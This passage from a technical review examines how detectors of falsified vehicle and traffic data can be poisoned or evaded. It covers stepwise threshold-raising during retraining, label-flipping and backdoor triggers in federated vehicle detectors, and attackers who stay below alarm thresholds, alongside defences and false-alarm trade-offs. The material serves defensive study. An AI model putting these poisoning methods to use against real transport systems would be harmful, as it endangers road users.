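| 3 | 0.15 | 1.30 | 4.03 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 4.57 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 5.04 |

Adding seven records, less than 7% of the total, stops the planned attack from triggering an alarm. Most of the change comes from the standard deviation, which a few distant records can strongly affect because it is calculated from squared distances from the average.

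Developers can make the threshold harder to move by replacing the average with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median distance from the median. For normally distributed data, the two thresholds are the same. With seven poisoned records, the median-based threshold rises only to about 3.35.

### Retraining in small steps

The seven records would trigger alarms if a clean detector were already running and developers discarded whatever it flagged. But many detectors retrain regularly on new data to keep up with gradual changes, which lets an attacker raise the alarm threshold in steps. In the example, ten false records of 2.9 metres per second fall below the original threshold of 3. Retraining on all 110 records raises the threshold to 4.1. Ten more records of 4.0 then avoid an alarm, and retraining again raises the threshold to 5.4. The attacker can now add 5 metres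 per second without triggering an alarm, and none of the 20 preparatory records triggered one either.

*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) and *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describe this kind of attack in industrial plants. In both, the attacker wants the detector to accept a false water level and poisons the sensor data that will be used to retrain it. *Can't Boil This Frog* assumes that the attacker knows the detector's weights and retraining schedule.

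An attacker may not need inside access to learn what a detector classifies as normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) points out that someone who eavesdrops on the same application can collect nearly the same normal data. Connected vehicles broadcast their messages by radio, so collecting this data would probably be easy on a road.

### Some detectors are easier to poison

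*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) compares detectors trained on contaminated data, again from industry rather than transport. Three methods that judge a record by comparing it with individual training records, such as its nearest neighbours, each lost more than 0.64 of F1 in their worst case. Four methods that summarise the data more broadly, including an isolation forest and a support vector machine, stayed within 0.068 of their clean scores. This is probably because a few poisoned records give a later attack close neighbours but hardly change a broad summary of the data.

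Developers can also try to clean the training set. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a method that tracks how closely an autoencoder reproduces each record early in training and removes records in sparse regions. Unlike TRIM, it does not require the number of bad records as an input. But an attacker might avoid removal by adding many similar records, so that the region they occupy is not sparse.

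*IMPACT* (2026) instead estimates how each training record influences the model, then relabels suspicious records as anomalies and learns from them. On some datasets, accuracy even improved as contamination increased. However, the paper addresses anomalies that enter training data by accident, and an attacker can choose records that are harder to recognise.

### One dataset, two possible roads

Cleaning can work only if poisoned data differ recognisably from honest data. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that the two do not always differ. In their setting, an operator has stored records from several sensors but does not know the equations of the system that produced them. An attacker can change any records that are not in protected storage. They proved that if even one sensor's records are unprotected, an honest dataset from one system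 can be identical to a poisoned dataset from another.

In a simple example, sensor 1 counts vehicles before a junction and sensor 2 counts them after it. Only sensor 1's records are protected. The operator doesn't know how many vehicles join from the side road.

| Minute | Stored count, sensor 1 | Stored count, sensor 2 | True count at sensor 2 if nobody joins | True count at sensor 2 if traffic doubles |
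|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 |

If no traffic joins at the junction, the stored data are correct. If traffic doubles there, the attacker has subtracted sensor 1's count from every record of sensor 2. The stored numbers are the same in both cases, so any detector that uses only these numbers must give the same answer for both roads. It will therefore either raise a false alarm on the first road or miss the attack on the second.

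The general proof follows the same steps. Let x be the state of the system, meaning the quantities that describe it at a given moment. Sensor 1 measures c₁·x and sensor 2 measures c₂·x.

1. Take an honest dataset from this system in which sensor 1 is not always zero.
2. Imagine a second system with the same dynamics and the same sensor 1, but whose sensor 2 measures (c₂ + α·c₁)·x, where α is any positive number.
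3. Let the attacker subtract α times sensor 1's reading from each record of sensor 2.
4. The stored value is (c₂ + α·c₁)·x − α·c₁·x = c₂·x, exactly as in the honest dataset.

In the example, c₁, c₂ and α are all 1. Adding sensors does not help, because the attacker has to change only one of them and the operator does not know how that sensor should relate to the others. Knowing the maximum number of sensors under attack does not help either.

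The theorem rules out a detector that can certify, from such records alone, that nobody has poisoned them. Some attacks may still look suspicious. Random numbers in sensor 2's records, for example, would probably fit no simple system.

### What a known measurement model changes

The second road is possible only because the operator does not know what sensor 2 should measure. If the operator knew that no side road existed, they would expect sensor 2's count to match sensor 1's after a short delay, and the attacker's subtraction would produce an obvious conflict.

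*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) gives the exact condition for detecting sensor attacks in linear systems whose equations are known. Without noise, a detector can find any attack on up to q sensors if and only if the full state can still be worked out after leaving out any q sensors. Identifying the false sensors and recovering the true state requires that the remaining sensors suffice after leaving out any 2q. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) also proves this requirement.

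If three sensors each measure a car's speed directly and read 20, 20 and 27, at least one reading is false. If at most one sensor is under attack, the 27 must be false. If two could be under attack, the detector still detects the conflict but cannot identify which readings are true.

Sensors can check each other only on quantities they can both determine. Wheel speed alone cannot show where a car is, so if an attacker shifts every GPS position by 4 metres from the start, the GPS and wheel-speed data do not conflict. A second, independent source of position would reveal the shift.

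Sensors are noisy, so Lee and colleagues raise an alarm only if a sensor's residual exceeds √p times the noise limit, where p is the number of sensors. For four sensors that measure the same speed with errors of at most 0.5 metres per second, the threshold is 1 metre per second. If at most one sensor is under attack, their formula guarantees that an undetected attack changes that sensor's reading by no more than 3 metres per second.

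Data from a period without attacks can partly replace knowledge of the equations. In *Detection and Identification of Sensor Attacks Using Partially Attack-Free Data*, Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg (2025) showed that attacks can be detected if the records contain a long enough clean interval, even if the operator does not know when it occurred and the attacker falsified every sensor the rest of the time. On the second road, for example, sensor 2 would count twice as many vehicles as sensor 1 on clean days and the same number on poisoned days.

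The proof assumes that the system never changes and that the operator adds a small random signal to its control input. A ramp meter could perhaps provide this signal by varying its timing slightly. But side-road traffic changes from day to day, so a changing ratio between two counters would be weaker evidence than it is in the proof.

### How far the theorem reaches

The 2026 theorem covers linear systems without noise. It assumes an attacker who knows the system, the data and how the data is stored. Shinohara and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker is unrealistic and use the assumption to study the worst case.

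These limits matter less than they may seem. The attack in the proof requires only sensor 1's readings and access to sensor 2's records. Allowing noise or nonlinear traffic would usually give the operator more possible explanations for the same dataset. The operator needs knowledge that rules out the second system.

The experiment in the paper is a simulation of a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, with no transport data. It tests controllers fitted to stored records, not detectors. The records of the cart's position and the pendulum's angle were protected, but those of the cart's speed were not. The training-time attack subtracted the position from each of the 120 speed records. Over 20 runs:

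- A standard controller fitted to all the records lost control every time.
- A controller fitted only to the protected records followed its target but broke the speed limit, because it ignored speed.
- A third controller started with the protected records, then used trusted live measurements to reconstruct the true speeds. It broke the speed limit slightly at first and then kept to all limits.

A simple physical check would have exposed this attack. If the cart stands still 1 metre to the right of its zero point, the poisoned record shows a speed of 1 metre per second to the left, although the position does not change. The theorem still holds because it assumes that nobody knows sensor 3 measures speed. Transport engineers usually know what their sensors measure, which gives them an advantage over a detector that has to learn it from the records.

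### Detectors that vehicles train together

In federated learning, vehicles train a detector together by sharing neural network weights instead of data. Each vehicle trains a network on its own labelled messages. In the versions below, it then sends the weights to other vehicles within radio range, averages the weights it receives with its own, and repeats the process. One vehicle's poisoned training data can therefore affect the detectors in many others.

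Three studies from the same research group tested training-time poisoning with the VeReMi Extension dataset, a public collection of simulated safety messages. The first two used 64,779 messages from morning rush-hour traffic with 100 vehicles, 94 of which had data. Their detectors looked for vehicles that flood the radio channel with messages, not for false positions or speeds.

In *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (Demir, Jafari and colleagues, 2025), vehicles that trained alone had an average accuracy of 0.68, and sharing raised it to 0.80. The researchers then flipped training labels, marking malicious messages as benign and benign ones as malicious.

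| Vehicles with poisoned data | Average accuracy, each label flipped with 50% probability | Average accuracy, all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25 of 94 (27%) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 47 of 94 (50%) | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 70 of 94 (74%) | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Flipping half the labels at random turns them into noise that partly averages out, but flipping all of them pushes the shared detector consistently in the wrong direction. When half the vehicles had all their labels flipped, average accuracy fell below the 0.68 that vehicles had reached alone with clean data.

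The researchers chose the vehicles that had been most accurate on their own, but an attacker might not know which ones those were. Choosing the vehicles with the most radio contacts did similar damage, with accuracies of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.54 when all labels were flipped. The researchers did not test a defence.

In the second study, *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Demir, Erpek and colleagues, 2025), the attacker relabelled malicious messages as benign but left benign ones alone, so the detector learned to miss attacks. When the attacker relabelled all the malicious messages of the 25 vehicles with the most contacts, the shared detector missed 55% of malicious messages. With 70 vehicles, it missed 85%. For 47 vehicles, the paper's table gives a miss rate of 81% and a detection rate of 33%, which should add up to 100%. The table probably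 swaps two values in that row, which would make the miss rate 67%.

The same study planted a backdoor by changing the position in some malicious messages to a trigger value and relabelling them as benign. In a vehicle that trained alone, poisoning 10% of the data made the detector miss 94% of malicious messages with the trigger. When vehicles shared their detectors' weights, poisoning ten vehicles raised the average miss rate for these messages to just over 20%, and the rate reached 90% only when 70 were poisoned.

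Demir and colleagues conclude that sharing makes vehicles more resistant. That is true for a poisoned vehicle, which benefits from its neighbours' clean data, but it may not hold for the whole network. If the ten poisoned vehicles trained alone and each missed about 94% of triggered messages, the average miss rate across all 94 vehicles would be only about 11%, because the other 84 would be almost unaffected. By this rough estimate, sharing weakens the attack in each poisoned vehicle but spreads it to the others.

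They tested a defence against each attack:

- **Relabelled messages.** The defence sorts messages into two clusters and removes those labelled benign that lie closer to the malicious cluster. It caught 78% of the poisoned records but also wrongly flagged 27% of benign ones. Detection of malicious messages improved by 23% on average.
- **Backdoor.** The defence removes records whose positions lie unusually far from the median, measured with the same median-based spread as in the speed example. Detection improved by 38% on average.

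The paper does not make clear whether these gains are relative or in percentage points. If a detector catches 15% of malicious messages, a 23% gain could raise that to 18% or to 38%. The first defence also used labels from before the attack to place its clusters, and a real defender might not have those labels. The second depends on the trigger being an unusual position, so it would probably miss a trigger near the median.

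In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) poisoned a detector's training data without changing any labels. They altered 10% of the benign training messages in each attacked vehicle, setting the most informative features to values typical of extreme malicious messages, so the detector learned to treat those values as benign. They then tested the attack by giving malicious messages the same values, so the test combined live falsification with poisoned training data.

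As the number of attacked vehicles grew, the attack succeeded more often, but accuracy on unaltered messages barely changed, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The defence scores each message labelled benign on five signs of poisoning, including its distance from typical malicious messages, the labels of its nearest neighbours and the number of near-identical copies. It relabels the most suspicious messages as malicious and removes some of the others. This kept the attack's success rate low without reducing accuracy on unaltered messages.

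The defence closely fits this attack because writing the same values into many messages creates near-identical copies, which one of the five scores counts. An attacker who varied the values would leave fewer copies, although the other four scores might still be high.

Vehicles could also inspect received weights instead of training data. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) proposes excluding updates that differ strongly from the majority, but acknowledges that this cannot guarantee protection once too many vehicles are compromised. This limit is easier to exceed without a central server, because each vehicle sees only its neighbours' updates, and most of those neighbours may be compromised even if most of the fleet is not.

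### Physical models also learn from data

Model-based detectors only partly avoid these problems. The laws of motion they use do not come from a training set, but engineers usually estimate the numbers in the equations from recorded data.

Noise levels are one example. The earlier Kalman filter test had a residual standard deviation of 2 metres and raised an alarm at 4.9 metres along one axis. Suppose engineers estimate that standard deviation from 100 recorded residuals, and an attacker replaces four of them with errors of 10 metres, two ahead and two behind. The average stays at zero, but the standard deviation rises to 2.8 metres and the alarm threshold to 6.9 metres. A filter that adjusts its noise settings while running has a similar weakness, but in this case the threshold is wrong from the first day of use.

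Poisoned noise data also weaken Lee and colleagues' guarantee. In the example with four speed sensors, if poisoned data double the noise limit from 0.5 to 1 metre per second, the alarm threshold also doubles, to 2 metres per second. An undetected attack could then change a reading by up to 6 metres per second instead of 3.

Flow-density curves also come from measurements. In another invented example, an engineer estimates the speed on an open road from four records, which have densities of 5, 10, 15 and 20 vehicles per kilometre and flows of 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 vehicles per hour. A least-squares line through zero gives 100 km/h. If an attacker lowers only the last flow to 1,400, the estimate drops to 84 km/h, because records at high density influence the slope most.

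If the detector allows a difference of 20 km/h from the curve, false reports of 70 km/h on an open road now pass, although the detector would have flagged them using the correct curve. True reports of 100 km/h still pass, so the operator doesn't see a surge in false alarms. But if the attacker lowered the curve by more than 20 km/h, true reports would start to trigger alarms.

Attacks on the vehicles themselves may distort the curve less. *Detecting subtle cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2023) calculates flow-density curves from a simulated ring road at different densities, with and without attacks on some of the cars. In at least one case, the attacks changed the curve little. They disturbed the cars as they drove but did not falsify the calibration records, so the result does not show how robust the curve is to false flows or densities.

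Car-following models are vulnerable in the same way, because engineers fit their parameters to recorded vehicle tracks. Wang and colleagues poisoned this kind of data to attack a lane-change model. They did not attack a car-following model, but using physical equations does not prevent someone from falsifying the data used to fit them.

Physical models do have an advantage, because their settings describe real quantities that engineers can check. An open-road speed of 84 km/h is suspicious on a motorway where most people drive at 100. The density of stationary traffic depends on vehicle length, and a value of 120 vehicles per kilometre allows about 8.3 metres for each. A GPS manufacturer's specification gives an independent estimate of the noise. By contrast, a neural network may have thousands of weights, and no one can say what any one of them should be.

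Some relationships between traffic quantities need no calibration. Position changes at the rate given by speed, flow is density times speed, and vehicles do not vanish between two counters. An attacker cannot change these rules by poisoning old records. But a detector that applies them still needs data on which roads join between the counters and how many vehicles use those roads. If it estimates the side-road traffic from unprotected historical counts, the operator again cannot tell honest records from poisoned ones.

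## How are false alarms traded against missed attacks?

Even a detector fitted to clean data sometimes mistakes noise for an attack, or an attack for noise. Moving the alarm threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. Most experiments in this section used live falsification. The exceptions are Wang's queue test, which used training-time poisoning, and two studies in which attackers tampered with traffic signals or cars.

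### One threshold, two errors

The chi-square test for GPS readings illustrates this trade-off. In the earlier example, the residual had a standard deviation of 2 metres along each axis of the map, and an attacker shifted the GPS position by 4 metres. The table shows four thresholds for a car that receives one reading per second. The last column gives the chance that the first shifted reading triggers an alarm.

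| Threshold | Clean readings that trigger an alarm | False alarms per hour | Chance of catching the first false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.61 | 10% | 360 | 54% |
| 5.99 | 5% | 180 | 42% |
| 9.21 | 1% | 36 | 20% |
| 13.82 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 6% |

Even a 1% false alarm rate produces 36 false alarms an hour in every car. Cutting that to about four an hour makes the detector miss 94% of these false readings.

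No threshold keeps both false alarms and missed attacks low, because noise alone often produces residuals as large as those in an attack. More accurate data would help much more than changing the threshold. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1 metre instead of 2, a test with a 1% false alarm rate would catch 87% of these poisoned readings instead of 20%.

### When attacks are rare, most alarms are false

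The false alarm rate does not show how far to trust an alarm. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all readings that are false:

precision = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·A)

Here p is the base rate, R is the recall and A is the false alarm rate.

Suppose one reading in 10,000 is false, and a detector has a recall of 84% and a false alarm rate of 1%. A million readings then contain 100 false ones, of which the detector catches 84. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the clean readings. Only 84 of the 10,083 alarms, or 0.8%, are correct.

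For half the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.0084%, or one false alarm every 3.3 hours in each car, without any loss of recall.

Computer security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that look for intruders in computer networks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrated the point with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

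The base rate also affects where the threshold should be. Suppose the 100 false readings in the million are all shifted by 4 metres, and the detector catches each one with the probability given in the table. Lowering the threshold from 13.82 to 9.21 would catch about 14 more of them and add about 9,000 false alarms. The lower threshold is worthwhile only if a missed false reading does more harm than about 640 false alarms. If false readings were 100 times as common, that figure would fall to about six.

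### Why test scores overstate precision

Researchers usually put many attacks into a test, because a test with one falsified reading in 10,000 would need an enormous amount of data. Including so many attacks makes precision much higher in the test than it would be on the road.

van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published a widely usable set of simulated messages between vehicles in Luxembourg. In each simulation, 10%, 20% or 30% of the vehicles falsify their live position reports. One of the simple checks they tested flags vehicles that have moved too little since their last message. It cannot detect an attacker who adds the same offset to every position, because the reported movement is still correct. Yet in dense traffic with 30% attackers, its precision against this attack was 0.3. A check that picks messages at random would get the same score. With one false message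 in 10,000, its precision would be 0.0001.

ROC AUC does not depend on the share of attackers in the data, so it does not show that a larger proportion of alarms are false when attackers are rare. Van der Heijden and colleagues therefore recommend precision and recall for unbalanced data, but precision measured with 30% attackers applies only to roads with about that share of attackers.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about fraudulent interactions such as phone calls, recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible base rates. Its example is a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of honest interactions. The defence's precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but only 8.3% if 0.1% are. The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to be more common. A road operator could limit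 checks to data that are about to change a signal plan or reroute many drivers.

An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between vehicles. Van der Heijden and colleagues found that the movement check's false alarms were concentrated in some of the receiving vehicles. Another check, which compares a car's reported speed with the distance between its last two positions, often wrongly flagged honest drivers when they braked for traffic lights, partly because the cars sent only one message per second. A detector with an acceptable average could therefore be useless at junctions.

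### The contamination setting

Wang's GPS experiment shows the effect of moving a learned detector's threshold. It used an isolation forest from a software library. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, developers can set "contamination" to the share of training records they believe are abnormal, and the software places the threshold so that the forest flags that share. A higher setting should therefore produce more correct alarms and more false ones.

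Wang tried three settings on the simulated trips:

| Contamination | Offset: precision / recall | Drift: precision / recall | Drift: false readings before the first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.65 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 / 0.99 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 2 |

Raising the setting above 0.1 only added false alarms against the constant offset, because the forest already caught nearly every false reading at 0.1. For the drift, a higher setting raised recall from 0.65 to 0.86 and shortened the delay, but precision fell from 0.80 to 0.62. Most of the gain in recall came from the step to 0.2, which Wang considers a good balance. The error in the car's estimated position during the drift test rose from 0.35 to 0.45 metres as alarms increased, perhaps because the car discards a true GPS reading after each false alarm.

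Wang does not report false alarm rates, but the forest's setting determines what share of the training records it flags. Those records came from trips without spoofing, so every one it flags is a false alarm. A setting of 0.2 therefore implies false alarms on about 20% of similar clean readings, or 720 an hour at one reading per second.

The reported precision is consistent with this estimate. If 40% of the test readings were false, false alarm rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would give precisions of 87%, 77% and 69% against the offset. Wang reports 86%, 77% and 69%. Since attacks lasted 20 seconds on average, a 40% share would mean trips of about 50 seconds, which is short but possible because 95% of the simulated trips covered less than 3 kilometres.

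If one reading in 10,000 were false, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 0.2. Even a rate of 0.1 would be far too high for everyday driving, and Wang did not test lower values.

In Wang's test of queue estimates, the setting had the opposite effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.46 and raised precision from 0.58 to 0.70. This is the reverse of what should happen. With the same training data and random splits, the forest still flags every signal cycle at 0.2 that it flagged at 0.1, so recall cannot fall.

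The two columns of results may have been swapped, or the two runs may have used different forests or attacked different cycles. Wang recommends a low setting for queue data to keep recall high. Unless the reversed result can be explained, developers should test this advice on their own data before following it.

### Waiting for several abnormal readings

A detector can reduce false alarms by waiting for several abnormal readings in a row. If each clean reading has a 1% chance of looking abnormal, independently of the others, the chance that three in a row will look abnormal is one in a million. At one reading per second, that would happen about once every 12 days.

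The rule also misses more attacks. If the detector recognises each false reading with a probability of 84%, it has a 59% chance of recognising all of the first three. The rule can never raise an alarm before the third reading, and an attacker who sends a true reading after every two false ones will never trigger it.

The benefit is also smaller in practice because errors are rarely independent. For example, GPS signals that reflect off tall buildings can give wrong positions for many seconds.

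Wang's isolation forest uses a milder version of this idea, a sliding window of three readings. It can still react to a single extreme value. Wang notes that a wider window would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks.

In the queue test, each step of the window is one signal cycle. With 90-second cycles, a detector that needed three abnormal cycles would take four and a half minutes to collect them.

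The window may also explain some of the poor results in that test, where Wang attacked randomly chosen cycles. If only one cycle is false, two of the three values in its window are normal, which makes the attack harder to detect. The false value also stays in the windows of the next two cycles. If the forest also flags those cycles, it raises two false alarms for every correct one.

*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) uses a much longer window to detect attackers who change the timing of traffic lights but leave the sensor data true. The detector learns the average vehicle counts at a junction and how the counts vary together. It then calculates how likely the latest counts would be in normal traffic, assuming a multivariate normal distribution, and raises an alarm if the likelihood is too low.

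One study simulated a single junction, with a month of normal traffic for training and another month for testing. With a 48-minute window, the detector raised no false alarms in the test month. It took about an hour to detect an attack that changed 4.4% of the signal schedule.

Even after a month of simulated traffic without false alarms, the true rate could be as high as three a month at the usual 95% confidence limit. A city with 100 such junctions could therefore have up to ten false alarms a day. The simulated traffic also arrived at a steady average rate, whereas a real junction has rush hours, crashes and roadworks.

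Control rooms face a similar choice when they use software to detect crashes. Caltrans advises them to decide whether detecting more incidents, raising fewer false alarms or responding quickly matters most, because systems that do better on either of the first two generally take longer to respond.

### Attackers who stay below the threshold

A detector's recall on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to its recall against an attacker who knows the detector and adjusts to it. For example, *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (2021) reports simulations in which a learned detector caught fewer than 3% of tampered cruise-control cars in all but one scenario.

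*Risk Assessment for Connected Vehicles under Stealthy Attacks on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Networks* (2021) examines how far a detector limits what an attacker can do without triggering an alarm. A detector that never catches such an attacker can still be useful if it forces the attacker to keep the falsification small.

*Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* gives the exact limit on how false a position an attacker can report without raising an alarm at the junction of driverless vehicles described earlier. The reported position can be up to η + b − C outside the range the vehicle could have reached, where C is the detector's running total, b is the constant it subtracts at each report and η is the alarm threshold.

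Suppose the threshold η is 3 metres, the constant b is 1 metre and the total starts at zero. The attacker can first report a position 4 metres outside the range, which raises the total to 3. After that, each report can be only 1 metre outside. If developers halve the threshold, the first jump shrinks to 2.5 metres, but later reports can still be 1 metre outside because b sets that limit. These 1-metre deviations add up over a lasting attack, since each new range starts from the last report.

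The paper recommends the smallest possible threshold. But when sensors are noisy, a smaller threshold causes more false alarms, so developers have to weigh the harm from those alarms against the damage an undetected attacker could do.

Laszka and colleagues found that this limit can make stealth unattractive to attackers. In their simulations, slight changes to the signal schedule stayed undetected for longer than large ones but blocked fewer vehicles in total. This result applies to one junction and one detector. It would not hold for a GPS drift that corrupts the detector's own prediction, because the error can then grow without limit.

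### A game between attacker and detector

Eghtesad and colleagues simulate an attacker that falsifies the live travel times in a navigation service, and they let the attacker and the detector learn from each other.

The attacker knows where every vehicle is and where it is going. The defender sees only the travel times on display, which may be false, and the recent history of those times. At each step, the defender decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack for good, while a false alarm has a fixed cost. The defender tries to minimise

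total travel time + cost per false alarm × number of false alarms

This formula replaces a hand-picked threshold. If the penalty for false alarms is high, the detector learns to wait for stronger evidence. The attacker can falsify data with no fixed limit on size, but larger changes are more likely to end the attack early.

A detector trained against one attack may do badly against another, so the defender may do better by choosing among several detectors at random. In an invented example, the defender has one detector for sudden jumps and one for slow drifts. The table shows the extra travel time in vehicle-hours.

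| | Jump attack | Drift attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jump detector | 10 | 40 |
| Drift detector | 30 | 20 |

If the defender always uses the drift detector, the attacker chooses a jump and causes 30 hours of delay. But if the defender uses the jump detector a quarter of the time, each attack causes 25 hours on average. If the attacker then uses each attack half the time, neither side can gain by changing its plan, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

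A real network has far too many possible plans for such a table, so Eghtesad and colleagues build one up gradually:

1. Start with an attacker who does nothing and a defender who never raises an alarm.
2. Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker that does as much harm as possible against the defender's current mix of plans.
3. Train a defender in the same way against the attacker's current mix.
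4. Add both new plans to the table and calculate the equilibrium.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until new plans bring hardly any improvement.

They tested the method on two randomly generated road networks and a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. One of the other defences was the Gaussian detector of Laszka and colleagues, adapted to check travel times instead of vehicle counts.

| Network | Junctions | Road links | Improvement over the best other defence |
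|---|---|---|---|
| Small random grid | 6 | 16 | 4% |
| Larger random grid | 20 | 55 | 34% |
| Sioux Falls | 24 | 76 | 14% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its conclusion gives a single figure of 22%, which matches none of them. The trained defender also performed well against two simpler kinds of attack that were not in its training. Even so, the strongest attack appears to have raised total travel time by 24% to 38% above normal, depending on the network.

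The results support training against an attacker who adapts, but they provide little evidence about false alarms because the comparison uses total travel time and does not list false alarms separately. The simulated traffic was also unusually regular. The number of vehicles on each route varied by only 0.05%, and the described set-up includes no crashes or public events. Eghtesad and colleagues expect the detector to learn to ignore such disruptions, but this experiment does not test that.

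A defender that faces frequent attacks in training may also learn to raise alarms too readily. An alarm counts as false only if no attack is under way at that moment, so the defender has few chances to raise a false one. On a real road, months could pass without an attack, so developers would have to include long attack-free periods in training to penalize false alarms realistically.

The equilibrium is also only approximate. Reinforcement learning may not find the most harmful attack, so a cleverer attacker could do more damage than in the simulations.

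### Alarm records from real roads

No transport operator appears to have published alarm records from a working detector of falsified data, so outsiders cannot check how often such detectors raise false alarms in daily use.

The closest comparison is with software that detects crashes and other incidents. Caltrans' *Preliminary Investigation* cites a 2012 paper that found traffic centres across the United States made limited use of this software because it raised too many false alarms and was hard to calibrate. A 2008 paper found a similar problem in England, where false alerts "added unnecessarily to the workload of control room operators". Crashes are probably far more common than data attacks, so if a detector of falsified data had the same false alarm rate, an even smaller share of its alarms would be real.

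*Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications* (Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector based on motion equations on 22.5 million real messages that vehicles had sent in field tests. The detector compares each reported value, such as speed, with the value implied by the others, and developers can adjust how large a difference it allows. It caught between about 85% and 95% of attacks, but these were simulated attacks that falsified live messages. A false alarm rate of 1% on 22.5 million messages would mean 225,000 false alarms.

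False alarms could also harm honest drivers, because an authority can revoke the digital certificates of a vehicle that repeatedly sends false data, and other vehicles need those certificates to trust its messages. *Misbehaviour Detection in V2X Communications* describes detecting such vehicles as a relatively undeveloped part of the certificate system used in many pilot projects. Testing detection on real roads is difficult and often infeasible, according to *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection*.

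Operators could publish useful figures without waiting for an attack. If attacks are very rare, almost every alarm is false, so the number of alarms per day is a good estimate of the number of false alarms. Operators would have to stage attacks to measure recall.

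## Does combining learning, physics and trusted data close the gaps?

To reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, researchers combine the two families of detector or add trusted data. They do this in three main ways:

- They calculate physical checks or residuals and give the results to a learned detector as inputs.
- They build equations of motion into the training of a learned detector.
- They compare suspect data with an independent trusted source.

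The experiments below tested live falsification, except for one that poisoned a detector's training data.

### Plausibility checks as inputs

A plausibility check is a simple test of whether a vehicle's message could be true. *Self-reliant misbehavior detection in V2X networks* (So, 2019) combined two such checks with learning on VeReMi, the public set of simulated messages from Luxembourg. VeReMi contains five attacks on reported positions: a constant position, a random position, the true position plus a constant offset, the true position plus a random offset, and a stop that never happened.

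So's location check uses a car's last reported position and speed to predict where it could be next. So took normal acceleration in one direction to be between −4.7 and 5.2 metres per second squared, at 95% confidence. A car that reported a speed of 20 metres per second in that direction should be between 15.3 and 25.2 metres further on a second later. A position outside this range counts as suspicious. So's formula leaves out the usual factor of ½ for acceleration, so the range is about twice as wide as it should be and more false positions pass.

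The movement check flags a car that reports moving although its first and last positions are identical.

In So's study, two learned classifiers took both results as input, along with four numbers that measure how far the car's change of position differs from its reported speeds. The classifiers were a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new record the label of the most similar training records. The last row of the table shows a check based on radio signal strength, which used no learned classifier.

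| Detector | All attacks: precision / recall | Constant offset: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Location check alone | 0.64 / 0.66 | 0.26 / 0.12 |
| Movement check alone | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.14 |
| Nearest neighbours with both checks | 0.89 / 0.62 | 0.56 / 0.19 |
| Support vector machine with both checks | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.18 |
| Signal strength | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.94 / 0.72 |

Compared with the location check, learning raised overall precision by more than 20 percentage points but slightly lowered recall. This trade-off was clearest for cars that reported a constant position. The movement check alone caught 99% of them, but 28% of its alarms were false. The support vector machine caught 83% and raised no false alarms.

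According to So, the four extra numbers may explain the higher precision, but the study did not include a test of the classifiers without the checks. *A Machine-Learning-Based Data-Centric Misbehavior Detection Model for Internet of Vehicles* (2021) comes closer to isolating the effect of the checks. On VeReMi, adding them to learned detection improved precision by 5% and recall by 2%. A classifier that already has the message data may therefore gain only a little from simple checks. Other physical inputs can matter far more. In the spoofed-rover experiment by Sabir and colleagues, the F1 score fell sharply without the running total of residuals.

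None of these combinations solved the problem of the constant offset, which leaves the reported movement consistent.

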